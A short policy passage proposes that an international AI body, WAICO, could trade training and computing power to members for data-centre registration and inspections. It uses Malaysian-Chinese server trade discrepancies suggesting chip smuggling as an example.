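Most non-nuclear states accepted nuclear inspections partly because they also got access to civilian nuclear technology. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a rule for frontier AI, WAICO could offer its members a similar bargain, giving them training and computing power in return for registering large data centres and admitting inspectors. It could also train local officials to keep the registers. Governments that distrust American institutions might accept these terms more readily from a body they had helped to found.

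This would be useful even though most members have little compute. Malaysia, a founding member, has large data centres and an important role in the chip trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Reliable Malaysian records would help any inspectorate account for chips in both countries, but China would have to let WAICO request records that might embarrass Chinese companies.
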